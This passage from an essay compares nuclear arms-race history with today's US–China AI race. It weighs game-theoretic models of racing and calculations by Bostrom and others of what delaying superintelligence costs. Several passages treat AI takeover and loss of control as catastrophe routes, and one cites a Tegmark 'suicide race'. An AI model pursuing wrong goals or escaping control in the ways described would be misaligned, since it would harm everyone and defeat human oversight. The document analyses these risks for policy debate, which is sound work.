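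The bomb's purpose had changed as well. Many of the scientists had joined the project to deter a German bomb, and they were now building a weapon for use against Japan, which had no bomb. According to Ord, Japan's programme had about 100 researchers and was short of uranium. Vannevar Bush, one of Roosevelt's chief scientific advisers, had told him in 1943 that a plan to use the bomb on Japan would change the project's emphasis. There was a serious argument for using the bomb to end the war sooner, but it was different from the argument for deterring Germany, and officials should have had to make it separately.

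On 1 June 1945 a committee advising Stimson concluded that the United States should use the bomb on Japan as soon as possible and without warning. Ten days later seven scientists at the Chicago laboratory, led by James Franck, responded with a report on the political consequences, *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945). The seven argued for demonstrating the bomb first, because a surprise attack would destroy the trust needed for international control and start an arms race. They also predicted that other countries might have bombs within ten years, according to the Nuclear Museum's *The Franck Report* (2017). In July Szilard and about 70 others petitioned the president to give Japan a chance to surrender on known terms, but neither the report nor the petition changed the plan.

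The Soviet Union tested a bomb four years later. Its spies had copied American work so successfully that, in Ord's judgment, the Manhattan Project's scientists did quite a lot to speed up the Soviet bomb, even though the United States had been racing against Nazi Germany.

### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

The project also had to deal with a risk to everyone on Earth. In the summer of 1942, at a small meeting of physicists in Berkeley, Edward Teller asked whether the heat of an atomic explosion could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. Fusion would release more heat, which might spread the reaction through the whole atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct Los Alamos, was worried enough to travel to Michigan to tell Compton. Meanwhile, Hans Bethe checked the idea, which he recalled finding "just incredibly unlikely" in an interview with Horgan in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity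 and the End of Earth*. Emil Konopinski later did more thorough calculations at Los Alamos.

The best-known version is a report that Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote in 1946, a year after the first test. Wiescher and Langanke (2024) explain the method in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*. Fusion gives energy to the nuclei, which pass some of it to the surrounding electrons. The hot electrons emit X-rays, which escape because air is transparent to them. The reaction can spread only if each heated region gains energy from fusion faster than it loses energy through radiation. The physicists called the ratio of the loss rate to the gain rate the safety factor. At a safety factor of 2, the air loses energy twice as fast as it gains it, so it cools and the reaction dies out.

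Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three physicists made the pessimistic assumption that, roughly, nuclei react whenever they touch. Energy losses still exceeded gains at every temperature. The safety factor's lowest value, about 1.6, occurred only at temperatures far beyond what the bombs then planned could produce. The physicists ended their report by calling for more work, because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support. In the early 1950s, researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure the reactions and found that fusion was less likely than the physicists had assumed. For security reasons, the researchers' superiors did not tell them directly the reason for the measurements.

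The often-repeated claim that the scientists put the odds of destroying the world at three in a million comes from a 1959 magazine interview with Compton by the novelist Pearl Buck. According to Buck, Compton had decided to stop if the chance was greater than three in a million, and calculation showed it was slightly less. The physicist Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, found no basis for such a number in the 1946 analysis, which compares energy gains with energy losses. A ratio of 1.6 isn't a probability. Bethe suggested to Kent, through an intermediary, that Compton had made the figure up and that it was far too large. Bethe had earlier written that Buck "completely misunderstood" Compton, but Kent points out that Compton apparently never corrected her. Horgan reports the figure as one in three million.

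If Compton did set that limit, it was surprisingly high. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to about 6,900 expected deaths, not counting anyone born later. But Compton did name a condition for stopping. Buck quoted him as saying it would be better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity, so Compton thought there was something worse than losing the race. Few people who make the rivalry claim say what they would consider worse than losing.

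Bethe was right about the physics, but Ord objects to how the scientists checked it. Secrecy prevented any outside review, and the people doing the calculation wanted their country to have the bomb. Ord also doubts that a handful of scientists in one country had the right to decide for everyone that the checking was good enough.

### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, years earlier than most American analysts had expected. The test started an argument about whether the United States should rush to build a hydrogen bomb, which uses an atomic explosion to set off fusion and can be hundreds of times more powerful than an atomic bomb. This time there was no doubt that the rival, the Soviet Union, could build nuclear weapons.

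The General Advisory Committee, a group of scientists who advised the Atomic Energy Commission, met at the end of October, and Oppenheimer chaired the meeting. All eight members present opposed an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb, even though they gave it a better than even chance of success within five years. Six of them, including Oppenheimer, signed a majority annex saying that the United States should never build the weapon, because it might become a means of genocide. They answered the rivalry claim by arguing that an American hydrogen bomb would not deter the Soviets from developing one, and that if the Soviets used theirs, America's large stock of atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate.

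Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wrote a minority annex that called the hydrogen bomb "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but their refusal was conditional. They wanted the United States to invite other countries to pledge not to develop it, and they thought the United States could probably detect another country's test even without inspectors. Their proposal was a way to test the rivalry claim instead of assuming it, much like the pause in AI research that Lifland proposes.

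Teller thought Soviet scientists were probably already working on a hydrogen bomb and that coming second would be disastrous. Lewis Strauss, one of the five atomic energy commissioners, wrote to President Truman that the United States had to be as completely armed as any possible enemy. He added that "a government of atheists" was unlikely to give up the weapon on moral grounds. The Joint Chiefs of Staff called a Soviet monopoly intolerable.

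Truman decided to go ahead with the hydrogen bomb on 31 January 1950. By one participant's account, the meeting took seven minutes. Truman asked whether the Russians could build one, and when his advisers said yes, he answered that there was no choice. Their answer did not establish that the Russians would build one regardless of what the United States did, and nobody had tried the offer that Fermi and Rabi proposed.

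The United States tested its first true hydrogen bomb on 1 November 1952. It yielded about 10 megatons, the energy of 10 million tons of TNT, but it was the size of a small building and no aircraft could carry it. In August 1953 the Soviet Union tested a smaller design of about 0.4 megatons that got part of its energy from fusion. In November 1955 it tested a true two-stage hydrogen bomb like the American one.

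Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, argued in *The Advisors* (1976) that the United States could have safely followed the committee's advice. It already had far more atomic bombs than the Soviets, and two weeks after its first hydrogen bomb it tested an ordinary fission bomb of half a megaton, enough to destroy a large city. If the Soviet test of 1953 had come as a surprise, the Americans could have started developing a hydrogen bomb then. In York's worst plausible case, the Soviets would have had a multi-megaton bomb a few years before the United States, but American bombers could still have destroyed Soviet cities in return. York thought this small risk was worth accepting for a chance of avoiding the weapon.

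The strongest argument against the view that the hydrogen bomb race could have been avoided comes from Andrei Sakharov, who worked on the Soviet bomb and later became a dissident. He wrote in his memoirs that Soviet leaders would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness. He had started work on fusion weapons in 1948, well before Truman's decision. But Stalin's government formally ordered that a hydrogen bomb be built within four weeks of Truman's announcement, so the announcement may have affected the pace of Soviet work.

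Sakharov's evidence weakens the rest of York's argument less, because York already assumes in his worst case that the Soviets go ahead. A better objection is that nobody in 1950 knew the Soviets would need until 1955. The spy Klaus Fuchs had given them early American ideas about fusion, and the Korean War began that June. A few years of Soviet monopoly might have frightened America's allies even if it didn't change who would win a war. York also had to assume that American scientists would find a workable design quickly when they needed one. Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found it in 1951, during the programme that York thought the country could have postponed.

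The rivalry claim was probably true, but the decision was still debatable, because knowing that a rival will go ahead isn't enough to determine how much harm waiting would do. In this case, the harm depended on what other weapons the United States had, how soon it would detect a Soviet test, and how fast it could respond.

### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile, which could reach the United States in about half an hour. The Soviets launched the satellite Sputnik in October. American officials feared that the Soviets would soon have enough missiles to destroy American bombers on the ground, leaving the United States unable to retaliate. John F. Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap" in 1960.

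Declassified National Intelligence Estimates, the agreed judgments of the American intelligence agencies, show how the forecasts fell.

| Date of estimate | Soviet intercontinental missiles ready to fire |
|---|---|
| August 1958 | Possibly 500 in 1961 or 1962 |
| February 1960 | 140 to 200 by mid-1961 |
| August 1960 | By mid-1961: 200 (Air Force), 150 (CIA), 50 (Army and Navy) |
| June 1961 | 50 to 100 now |
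| September 1961 | 10 to 25 now |

Even the last figure was probably too high. Later accounts put the number at about four, when the United States had around forty.

The analysts had too few photographs because American U-2 spy planes had covered only part of the Soviet Union before the Soviets shot one down in May 1960, ending the flights. Instead, they mostly estimated how many missiles Soviet factories could produce. Like Compton in 1942, they inferred what a rival was doing from what it was able to do. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged them by boasting that his country was turning out missiles like sausages. In fact, the first Soviet missile was expensive and clumsy, and he had chosen to wait for a better one.

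The agencies' conflicting estimates in August 1960 also matched their interests fairly closely. The Air Force, which wanted more missiles, gave the highest estimate, and the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave the lowest. The lowest estimates were closer to the truth, though budget politics may have been as much the reason as better reasoning.

The first successful Corona satellite returned its film in August 1960, and within about a year analysts had seen enough of the Soviet Union to rule out a large hidden missile force. In October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, a senior Pentagon official, said publicly that the United States was well ahead.

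The American build-up went on anyway. By 1967 the country had 1,000 Minuteman missiles on land and 656 Polaris missiles on submarines. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary who oversaw most of this, admitted that year that the United States would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had had better information about Soviet plans. The Air Force had wanted far more than 1,000 Minutemen, so knowing the truth about the gap may have helped McNamara to refuse. But the American build-up helped to start a race that had not existed in 1960. The Soviets responded with a build-up of their own, and by about 1970 they had more intercontinental missiles than the United States.

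### Who bore the harm

The United States and the Soviet Union never used these weapons on each other, but testing them injured people who had no part in the decision. On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Ord recounts that its designers expected 5 megatons and got three times that. They had assumed that lithium-7, one of two forms of lithium in the fuel, would contribute no energy, but it contributed more than the other form. Ord cites this as a reason for caution about the atmospheric calculation, since the Bravo scientists had worked on their problem for longer and knew more about fusion than those who made that calculation.

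Radioactive ash fell on the atolls of Rongelap, Ailinginae and Utrik, where more than 200 Marshall Islanders were living. The US Navy began moving them about two days later. Many had radiation burns and lost hair, and many later developed thyroid tumours. The people of Rongelap went home in 1957 after the United States assured them it was safe, but left again in 1985 because they no longer believed this. The ash also fell on the *Lucky Dragon*, a Japanese fishing boat outside the announced danger zone. All 23 of the crew fell ill, and the radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September. The United States paid Japan $2 million the following January without accepting legal liability.

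Marshall Islanders waited much longer. A 1986 agreement set up a $150 million fund and barred further claims in American courts. A tribunal created under the agreement later awarded more than $2 billion, but the fund ran out after paying a small fraction of that.

The United States also set off about 100 nuclear explosions above ground in Nevada between 1951 and 1962, and officials assured people living downwind that there was no danger. When residents sued, a federal judge found in 1984 that the government had been negligent. An appeals court overturned the ruling three years later because the law protected the government from lawsuits over such policy decisions. Congress apologised in 1990 and offered $50,000 to people who had lived in certain counties and later developed certain cancers. People who had lived near the site of the first atomic test, in New Mexico, became eligible only in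 2025, 80 years after the test, when Congress also raised the payment to $100,000.

The United States was rich enough to pass the compensation test, but it took decades of lawsuits and lobbying to make it pay, and many of the injured died first. Congress could have arranged payment in advance, as it did for civil nuclear power in a 1957 liability law. Supporters of testing might answer that deterrence also protected the people of Nevada, but it did much less for Marshall Islanders and Japanese fishermen, who could not vote for the government that ran the tests.

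### How far the comparison with AI holds

The mistakes seem likely to recur, because they came from ordinary habits of reasoning and did not depend on the physics of bombs. People with little information about a rival assumed it would do whatever they would do. Institutions with money and careers invested in a programme found new reasons to continue it. Work done to get ahead of one country leaked to another.

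But the cases differ in who is racing. Governments ran the nuclear programmes, and a president could stop one by signing an order. Private companies build frontier AI, and several compete within each country, so one leader's restraint has less effect. Ord adds that, unlike in 1939, the world is not on the brink of total war, and that the new technologies are not weapons, so he hopes they need not produce the same arms race. The nuclear comparison fits national AI programmes seeking a military lead better than it fits companies selling commercial products.

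AI development is only partly secret. No outsider could examine the atmospheric calculation before the first atomic test, but anybody can try an AI model once a company has released it. Trying released models helps people judge how far behind a competitor's products are, but it helps much less in judging the models that companies keep for their own use or what a government laboratory plans to do next year.

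AI also has civilian benefits that bombs lack. If the United States had built its hydrogen bomb three years later, no patient would have gone without a treatment. We can therefore learn almost nothing from nuclear history about the harm of delaying AI, and York's conclusion that waiting would have done little harm doesn't apply to AI. The nearest nuclear equivalent to AI's civilian benefits is the claim that the atomic bomb saved lives by ending the war with Japan sooner, and that benefit did depend on speed.

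The most important difference may be that AI is harder to count than bombs or missiles. A missile needs a launch pad, which a satellite can photograph, and a nuclear explosion scatters debris that aircraft can collect. Rendall and colleagues observe that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", and that tests of its capabilities are imprecise and often wrong. Satellites can find a data centre, but their photographs don't show how good the models inside are or what anyone intends to do with them. Even though everyone involved agreed on what a missile was, it took four years for evidence to disprove the missile gap.

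## Testing the rivalry claim: AI companies, the United States and China

AI is hard to count, so anyone testing a rivalry claim about it has to rely on released models, official statements and the rival's incentives. The claim is easier to test when split into five questions.

1. Who is the rival: one company, a country's whole industry, or a government?
2. How far behind is it, and by what measure?
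3. What would it gain by arriving first, and how long would the gain last?
4. Would it go slower if this actor went slower?
5. Could the two sides agree to slow down, and could each check that the other had done so?

Someone who says "if we don't build it, China will" has answered only the first question, and only vaguely.

### Three situations that people call a race

Suppose two states, A and B, each choose whether to race towards powerful AI or hold back. The numbers below are illustrative. A's payoff comes first in each cell, and higher is better.

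The first situation is the prisoner's dilemma, with the lower payoff that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give to a shared race.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A state that has promised to hold back still gains by cheating, so promises don't help here. Penalties might help, since sanctions that cut the cheater's payoff from 4 to 2, for example, would turn the game into a stag hunt.

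| Stag hunt | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The stag hunt takes its name from Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, though each is tempted to chase a hare instead. State A does better to hold back if B holds back (a payoff of 5 against 3) and to race if B races (1 against 0). Each state wants to do whatever the other does, so the problem is mainly one of trust.

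If B will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 5*p* to A and racing is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), so A does better by holding back when *p* is above one third. The threshold is higher if being left behind is worse for A. If A rates that outcome at −10 instead of 0, it needs to be about 85 per cent sure that B will hold back. Someone who expects a Chinese lead to bring lasting tyranny can therefore agree that the situation is a stag hunt and still want to race.

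| Contest that is bad even for the winner | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | −5, −5 |
| A races | −5, −5 | −8, −8 |

In this last situation, whoever builds the technology is likely to lose control of it, which would harm everyone. Two racers are worse than one because both cut corners, so A should hold back even if it is certain that B will race. Mateusz, who wrote about AI races for the research group Convergence Analysis, quotes the physicist Max Tegmark, who calls such a contest a "suicide race".

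Katja Grace argues that people can race without being in a situation that rewards racing. If champions play furious chess at an event where all the prizes are for draughts, their effort doesn't make it a chess tournament. Companies that hurry to build AI show what they believe about the rewards, and they may be wrong. Grace also compares AI to the Trojan horse: a city shouldn't drag one through its gates just because other cities are doing so. People cite the race to excuse great harm to others and to dismiss negotiation, but both arguments require a situation that actually rewards racing.

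In the Time essay, Grace lists the facts that decide which situation applies, including how much a slower pace improves safety, how far one developer's precautions protect everyone, whether coming second is a small loss or a disaster, and how others respond. But Grace's distinction doesn't settle what to do about a rival who has misread the situation. If B races by mistake in a stag hunt, A's best reply is still to race, and A can ignore B's mistake only in the game shown in the last table.

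### Most technologies were not races

In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, Scott Alexander argues that electricity, cars and computers made Edison, Ford and Gates rich but hardly changed the balance of power between countries, and that every developed country ended up with all three. He thinks nuclear weapons were different because a country either has them or doesn't. He expects AI to be more like stealth bombers, where a country that is behind just has slightly worse planes.

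Alexander makes one exception, for a fast takeoff, in which AI improves itself so quickly that a six-month lead becomes enormous overnight. But people are also most likely to lose control in this case, because nobody would have time to test one version before the next arrived. He complains that people call AI an ordinary technology when someone raises safety, but a decisive one when someone proposes a delay.

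This is a good test of consistency, but Alexander's two cases leave out many possibilities between them. A year's lead in cyberattack or missile defence could matter without a fast takeoff, and he concedes that AI might tip the balance of a badly timed war. Looking only at today's developed countries also leaves out some of the losers. Countries that industrialised early colonised many that industrialised late, although the latecomers were behind by decades rather than months.

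In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) object that AI has no finish line. The space race ended with a Moon landing, but military AI will keep improving. They argue that a country could win for good only by conquering its rival, permanently destroying the rival's ability to do AI research, or threatening it into submission. Politicians who talk about winning rarely say they mean any of these.

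### The case for racing

In *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) reconstruct in three steps how supporters of racing think someone could win. First, AI takes over most AI research, so whoever has the best AI also improves it fastest. Second, the leader uses its AI to develop new weapons and defences, such as drone swarms, cyberattacks that stop a rival from retaliating, and missile defences good enough to defeat nuclear deterrence. Third, the leader uses or threatens force to shut down every other AI programme, which makes its lead permanent.

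A short lead might be enough if automated research speeds up progress. Suppose A is always six months ahead of B. If the amount of research that AI can do doubles every year, A's AI can do about 1.4 times as much as B's. If automated research cuts the doubling time to one month, the same lead lets A's AI do 64 times as much. Aschenbrenner thought it plausible that a lead of "mere months" could be decisive.

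A lead could also be worth having without any of this. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan predicts that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits.

The case also depends on who would hold the power. A government with a decisive advantage and AI surveillance might never face a successful revolt, so an authoritarian victory could last far longer than any past tyranny. Rendall and colleagues, who oppose racing, call this fear reasonable. Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, goes further and asserts premise 5, saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", without estimating either risk.

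Finally, supporters doubt that any agreement would hold. AI advances partly through better algorithms, which are much easier to hide than missiles. Even Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect that better algorithms and hardware will eventually let developers surpass today's frontier without big data centres, which would leave inspectors much less to inspect. Inspections can also expose secrets. If nobody can detect cheating, an honest state risks getting the 0 in the first table while its rival gets the 4.

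Aschenbrenner therefore wanted the United States to win first and negotiate afterwards. Once its victory was clear, it would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology.

### The case against racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant many of these assumptions and still conclude that racing is bad for the country that races. They list five routes to catastrophe. AI with the wrong goals could take over, or people could misuse AI that obeys them. A rival could start a war to stop the leader. Smaller disruptions could add up until society collapses, or competition could lead people to gradually hand over power to AI. Alignment research directly addresses only the first route. Preventing the others also requires laws, treaties and changes in institutions,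 and a race leaves less time to make them.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that winning the race would bring a decisive advantage. Such an advantage may require being fifteen steps ahead instead of one, and a rival can stay close by copying, stealing or sabotaging. They report that AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where the top level can stop the best-resourced state attackers. In the earlier arithmetic, if theft cuts B's lag from six months to one, A's advantage falls from a factor of 64 to a factor of two. A supporter of racing can reply that security will improve, perhaps with AI's help, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that it might. But a country relying on this reply should secure its AI companies before it speeds them up.

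Because they have doubts about the prize, they lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, the same as for mutual restraint. They write that racing is then no longer the dominant strategy, but it still ties with restraint if the rival holds back and beats it if the rival races, so a state loses nothing by racing. The game becomes a stag hunt only when they raise the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5, to reflect what cooperation and deterrence could achieve. Their case therefore depends heavily on cooperation being feasible, and they don't estimate how likely it is.

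The deterrence they describe is a threat to sabotage any project that gets close to superintelligence. They think it might buy time, but can't tell whether it would be more likely than a race to lead to nuclear escalation.

Rendall and colleagues criticise Aschenbrenner's plan more directly. It assumes that China wouldn't start a war while the United States approached superintelligence, and that Washington would care enough about safety to use its lead to improve it. They see little sign of such concern in the Trump administration and add that an American monopoly could empower a dictator at home. They admit it is hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear-armed rival over seemingly harmless data centres. But the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba, and a large share of the world's advanced chips come from Taiwan, where war is already a danger.

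They also point out that no state wants its rival to lose control of superintelligence, so each has a reason to share its safety methods, as the United States did when it told the Soviet Union about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing needs no inspectors, so it avoids the verification problem, but it wouldn't slow anyone down.

### Is China racing?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, looked for signs of a Chinese race to AGI in public rhetoric, investment and the concentration of resources. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that he found no support for the idea in any of them. Rendall and colleagues quote him calling the story of a Chinese race for lasting dominance "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", and note that much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry.

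Mateusz found much the same in early 2025. AI was one of the Chinese Communist Party's many priorities, and the party seemed mostly interested in specific uses of it. The journalist Garrison Lovely had also checked the 2024 report in which a US commission proposed a Manhattan Project for AGI, and found that it cited no evidence that China's government meant to use AGI to gain a decisive advantage.

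This is good evidence that China had not entered an all-out race by 2025, but weaker evidence about what it will do next. A government with a secret programme wouldn't announce it, and Rendall and colleagues limit their claim to China's public behaviour. The chief executive of Alibaba, a Chinese technology company, has called AGI its main objective. A story that Americans promote may also still be true. Ó hÉigeartaigh mainly disputes the claim that China is racing, and thinks it plausible that AI could at some point let a leader keep its advantage indefinitely.

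At the White House in September 2026, Xi Jinping urged safeguards to keep AI "under human control", while Donald Trump resisted curbs, as The Business Times reported in *‘Under human control’* (2026). Xi's statement is weak evidence that China would hold back, because such statements are easy to make and the country that is behind has the most to gain if the leading country slows down. The United States could test it by proposing a specific limit with inspections.

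### How far behind is China?

Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research group, estimated that Chinese models trailed American ones in performance by 6 per cent in June 2026. The gap had been 9 per cent in May and averaged 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). A model from the Chinese company Zhipu had topped a ranking for coding by AI agents, and another Chinese company, Moonshot, then released a strong model.

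In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at about 3 per cent, the lowest on record. China Daily belongs to the Chinese state, which has reasons to advertise progress. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind. Ahmed linked this partly to export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training one model on another's outputs).

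These figures may conflict less than they seem to. A gap of 3 per cent is about three months if the leading models' scores rise by 1 per cent a month, but about nine months if they rise by only a third of a per cent a month, perhaps because the models are close to the maximum score. The figures don't cover models that companies keep for internal use, which matter most if AI is going to automate AI research.

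A small gap supports the rivalry claim because China would take the lead sooner if the United States paused. Amodei thinks the small gap also limits how far American companies can slow down on their own. But how fast the gap is shrinking weakens the claim, because it suggests that leads are hard to keep and that a decisive advantage is less likely, unless automated research changes the pattern.

### Does American speed make China faster?

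Arbel and Tokson argue that a leader often speeds up its followers. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, which spends extra computation on a problem before answering. OpenAI said little about its methods, but the release showed that the approach worked. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which used the same approach. Anthropic has also accused three Chinese companies of distilling its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges.

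Some technological leads do last for decades. Arbel and Tokson mention stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips, where leaders have stayed ahead because the work depends on factories and on skills that are hard to write down. They think AI knowledge spreads more easily, through papers, public access to models and researchers who change jobs.

If they are right, an American slowdown would slow China somewhat too. The size of the effect is uncertain, because DeepSeek might have developed a reasoning model without seeing o1. The effect should also shrink as the gap closes, since a developer that has nearly caught up can find the next step by itself.

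### What the two governments agreed in autumn 2026

The US and Chinese governments were both voicing concern about AI's risks by September 2026, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). Later that month, after a three-day summit in Washington, they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

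Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The article also reported that the United States had tightened limits on chip exports to China just before the meeting. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi again called for human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

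The most specific result concerns military AI. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the next day that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this will work.

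Nothing reported from these talks limits how fast either country develops AI, but the talks are evidence against the claim that the two governments can't agree on anything about it. Arms control between Washington and Moscow began just as modestly, with a hotline in 1963, nine years before they first agreed to limit their missiles.

A limit on speed would need inspections and penalties. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think frontier AI may keep requiring large computing clusters, which are relatively easy to monitor. If so, a limit could be enforceable for some years, which would be useful if the aim is to gain time for safety work. They concede there are few concrete proposals for enforcement. It is also unclear whether either government would accept the monitoring.

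### Rivalry between companies is a separate claim

Much of the evidence people cite for an AI race is about companies. They respond to one another's releases within weeks, and Arbel and Tokson write that they change places on the leaderboards every month. This is good evidence that if one company delays a model, its customers will soon find something similar elsewhere. But it provides very little evidence about whether China's government would race towards superintelligence if the United States held back, since OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would have reason to compete even if China had no AI industry.

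Evidence about governments doesn't establish the companies' version of the claim either. Even if the Chinese government were certainly racing, and one American company delayed a model by two months, another American company would probably overtake it first, and the national lead would hardly change. The delay would matter to that lead only if no other American developer were close behind, or if the whole industry slowed together. A company that cites China to defend its own release date needs to show that one of these is true.

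The companies and the countries are also competing for different things. Amadori and colleagues quote an investor pitch in which Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would get too far ahead for anyone to catch up. Arbel and Tokson described the lead changing monthly in May 2026, which is evidence against that prediction, though automated research could still prove it right. Even then, one American company's permanent lead over another wouldn't protect anyone from an authoritarian state.

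The distinction also applies inside China. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three American companies at the frontier with a changing group of dozens in China. Competition between Zhipu and Moonshot may explain a quick Chinese release better than any government plan does. With so many developers, one company's restraint would barely slow the country, so an agreement to slow down would have to be with the government, which can bind them all.

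The two rivalries affect each other, though not always in the way companies suggest. OpenAI released o1 in competition with other American companies, and if Arbel and Tokson are right about o1's effect on DeepSeek, the release helped shrink the American lead over China.

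## Calculating what delay costs

If a developer, or a whole industry, could slow down without a rival taking its place, the decision would depend on how large the benefits of AI are, how much of them a delay would forfeit, and how much risk it would remove. Researchers who have tried to calculate this reach very different answers. By one calculation, a delay of 10 million years would be worthwhile if it slightly lowered the risk of extinction. By another, humanity should sometimes launch superintelligence immediately, even with a 50% chance that it kills everyone.

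### Counting everyone who might ever live

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) begins with what looks like an argument for hurrying. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10^13 stars. If an average star could support 10 billion people, each second of delay in settling the supercluster would lose more than ten trillion possible lives. If computers built around the stars could run simulated minds, the loss would be about 10^29 lives a second.

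Bostrom then uses the same numbers to argue that reducing risk matters more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few years loses a tiny fraction of the possible lives, while extinction loses all of them. Since one per cent of a billion years is 10 million years, he concludes that lowering the risk of extinction (or of some equally permanent failure) by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. By the same arithmetic, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by one in a billion.

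It hardly matters whether the number of lives is 10^13 or 10^29 a second, because it multiplies both sides of the comparison. The conclusion depends on giving people who may never exist the same weight as people who already do. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, object that this reasoning would require people alive today to make extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk, so democratic governments can't base policy on it. They argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes.

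Even someone who counts future people has a reason not to delay superintelligence, because something else might destroy humanity in the meantime. In a 2021 model, Binder weighs this background risk against the one-off risk of launching superintelligence. Suppose launching now has a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone, safety work cuts that chance by a tenth each year, and other causes have a 0.1 per cent chance of ending humanity each year. Humanity is then most likely to survive if it waits about 29 years, by which time the launch risk is just under 1 per cent. If the background risk is 1 per cent a year, the best wait is about eight years.

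The 2003 paper also considers the person-affecting view, which gives weight only to people who already exist or will exist anyway. It predicts that people who hold this view would emphasize speed more, because those alive now must survive long enough to benefit.

### Counting only people alive now

In 2026 Bostrom worked out that second view in detail. In his simplest calculation the highest acceptable risk is 97 per cent, a figure that comes from comparing two lifespans. Global life expectancy is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30, so a person of median age has roughly 40 years left. Healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries have a yearly death rate of about 0.07 per cent, and someone who always kept that rate would live 1 ÷ 0.0007, or about 1,400, years on average. The highest acceptable risk is therefore 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 per cent.

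The result depends heavily on the figure of 1,400 years. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy from 40 years to only 60, the highest acceptable risk would be 1 − 40/60, or 33 per cent.

To allow for waiting, Bostrom assumes that people die at a constant yearly rate *m*₀ before launch and a much lower rate *m*₁ after a successful one. The launch risk starts at *p*₀ and falls at a continuous rate *r* as safety work proceeds. Average remaining life, if launch happens after *t* years, is

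E(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*))/*m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *p*₀e^(−*rt*))/*m*₁.

The first term is the life people can expect to live before launch. The second is the share of people who survive until launch, multiplied by the chance that it succeeds and by the long life that follows. Setting the rate of change of E to zero gives a simple rule, which is to wait until the risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*).

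With *m*₀ = 1/40, *m*₁ = 1/1,400 and a risk that falls by 10 per cent a year (*r* ≈ 0.105), the break-even risk is about 19 per cent. At a risk of 20 per cent, another year's safety work removes two percentage points of risk. But 2.5 per cent of people die during that year, and four-fifths of them, about 2 per cent of people, would have survived a launch. Once the risk falls below the break-even level, waiting loses more lives than it saves.

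The table applies Bostrom's formulas to a launch risk of 20 per cent that falls by a tenth each year. Each later row changes only one input.

| Input changed | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 months | 19% |
| Risk starts at 5% | None | 5% |
| Risk starts at 50% | 9 years | 19% |
| Risk falls by 1% a year | None | 20% |
| Risk falls by 50% a year | 2.6 years | 3% |
| Life expectancy after success is 60 years | 11 years | 6% |
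| People die before launch at 0.76% a year | 11 years | 6% |
| People discount future years by 3% a year | 2.6 years | 15% |
| Extra years lose value as life gets longer | 3 years | 14% |
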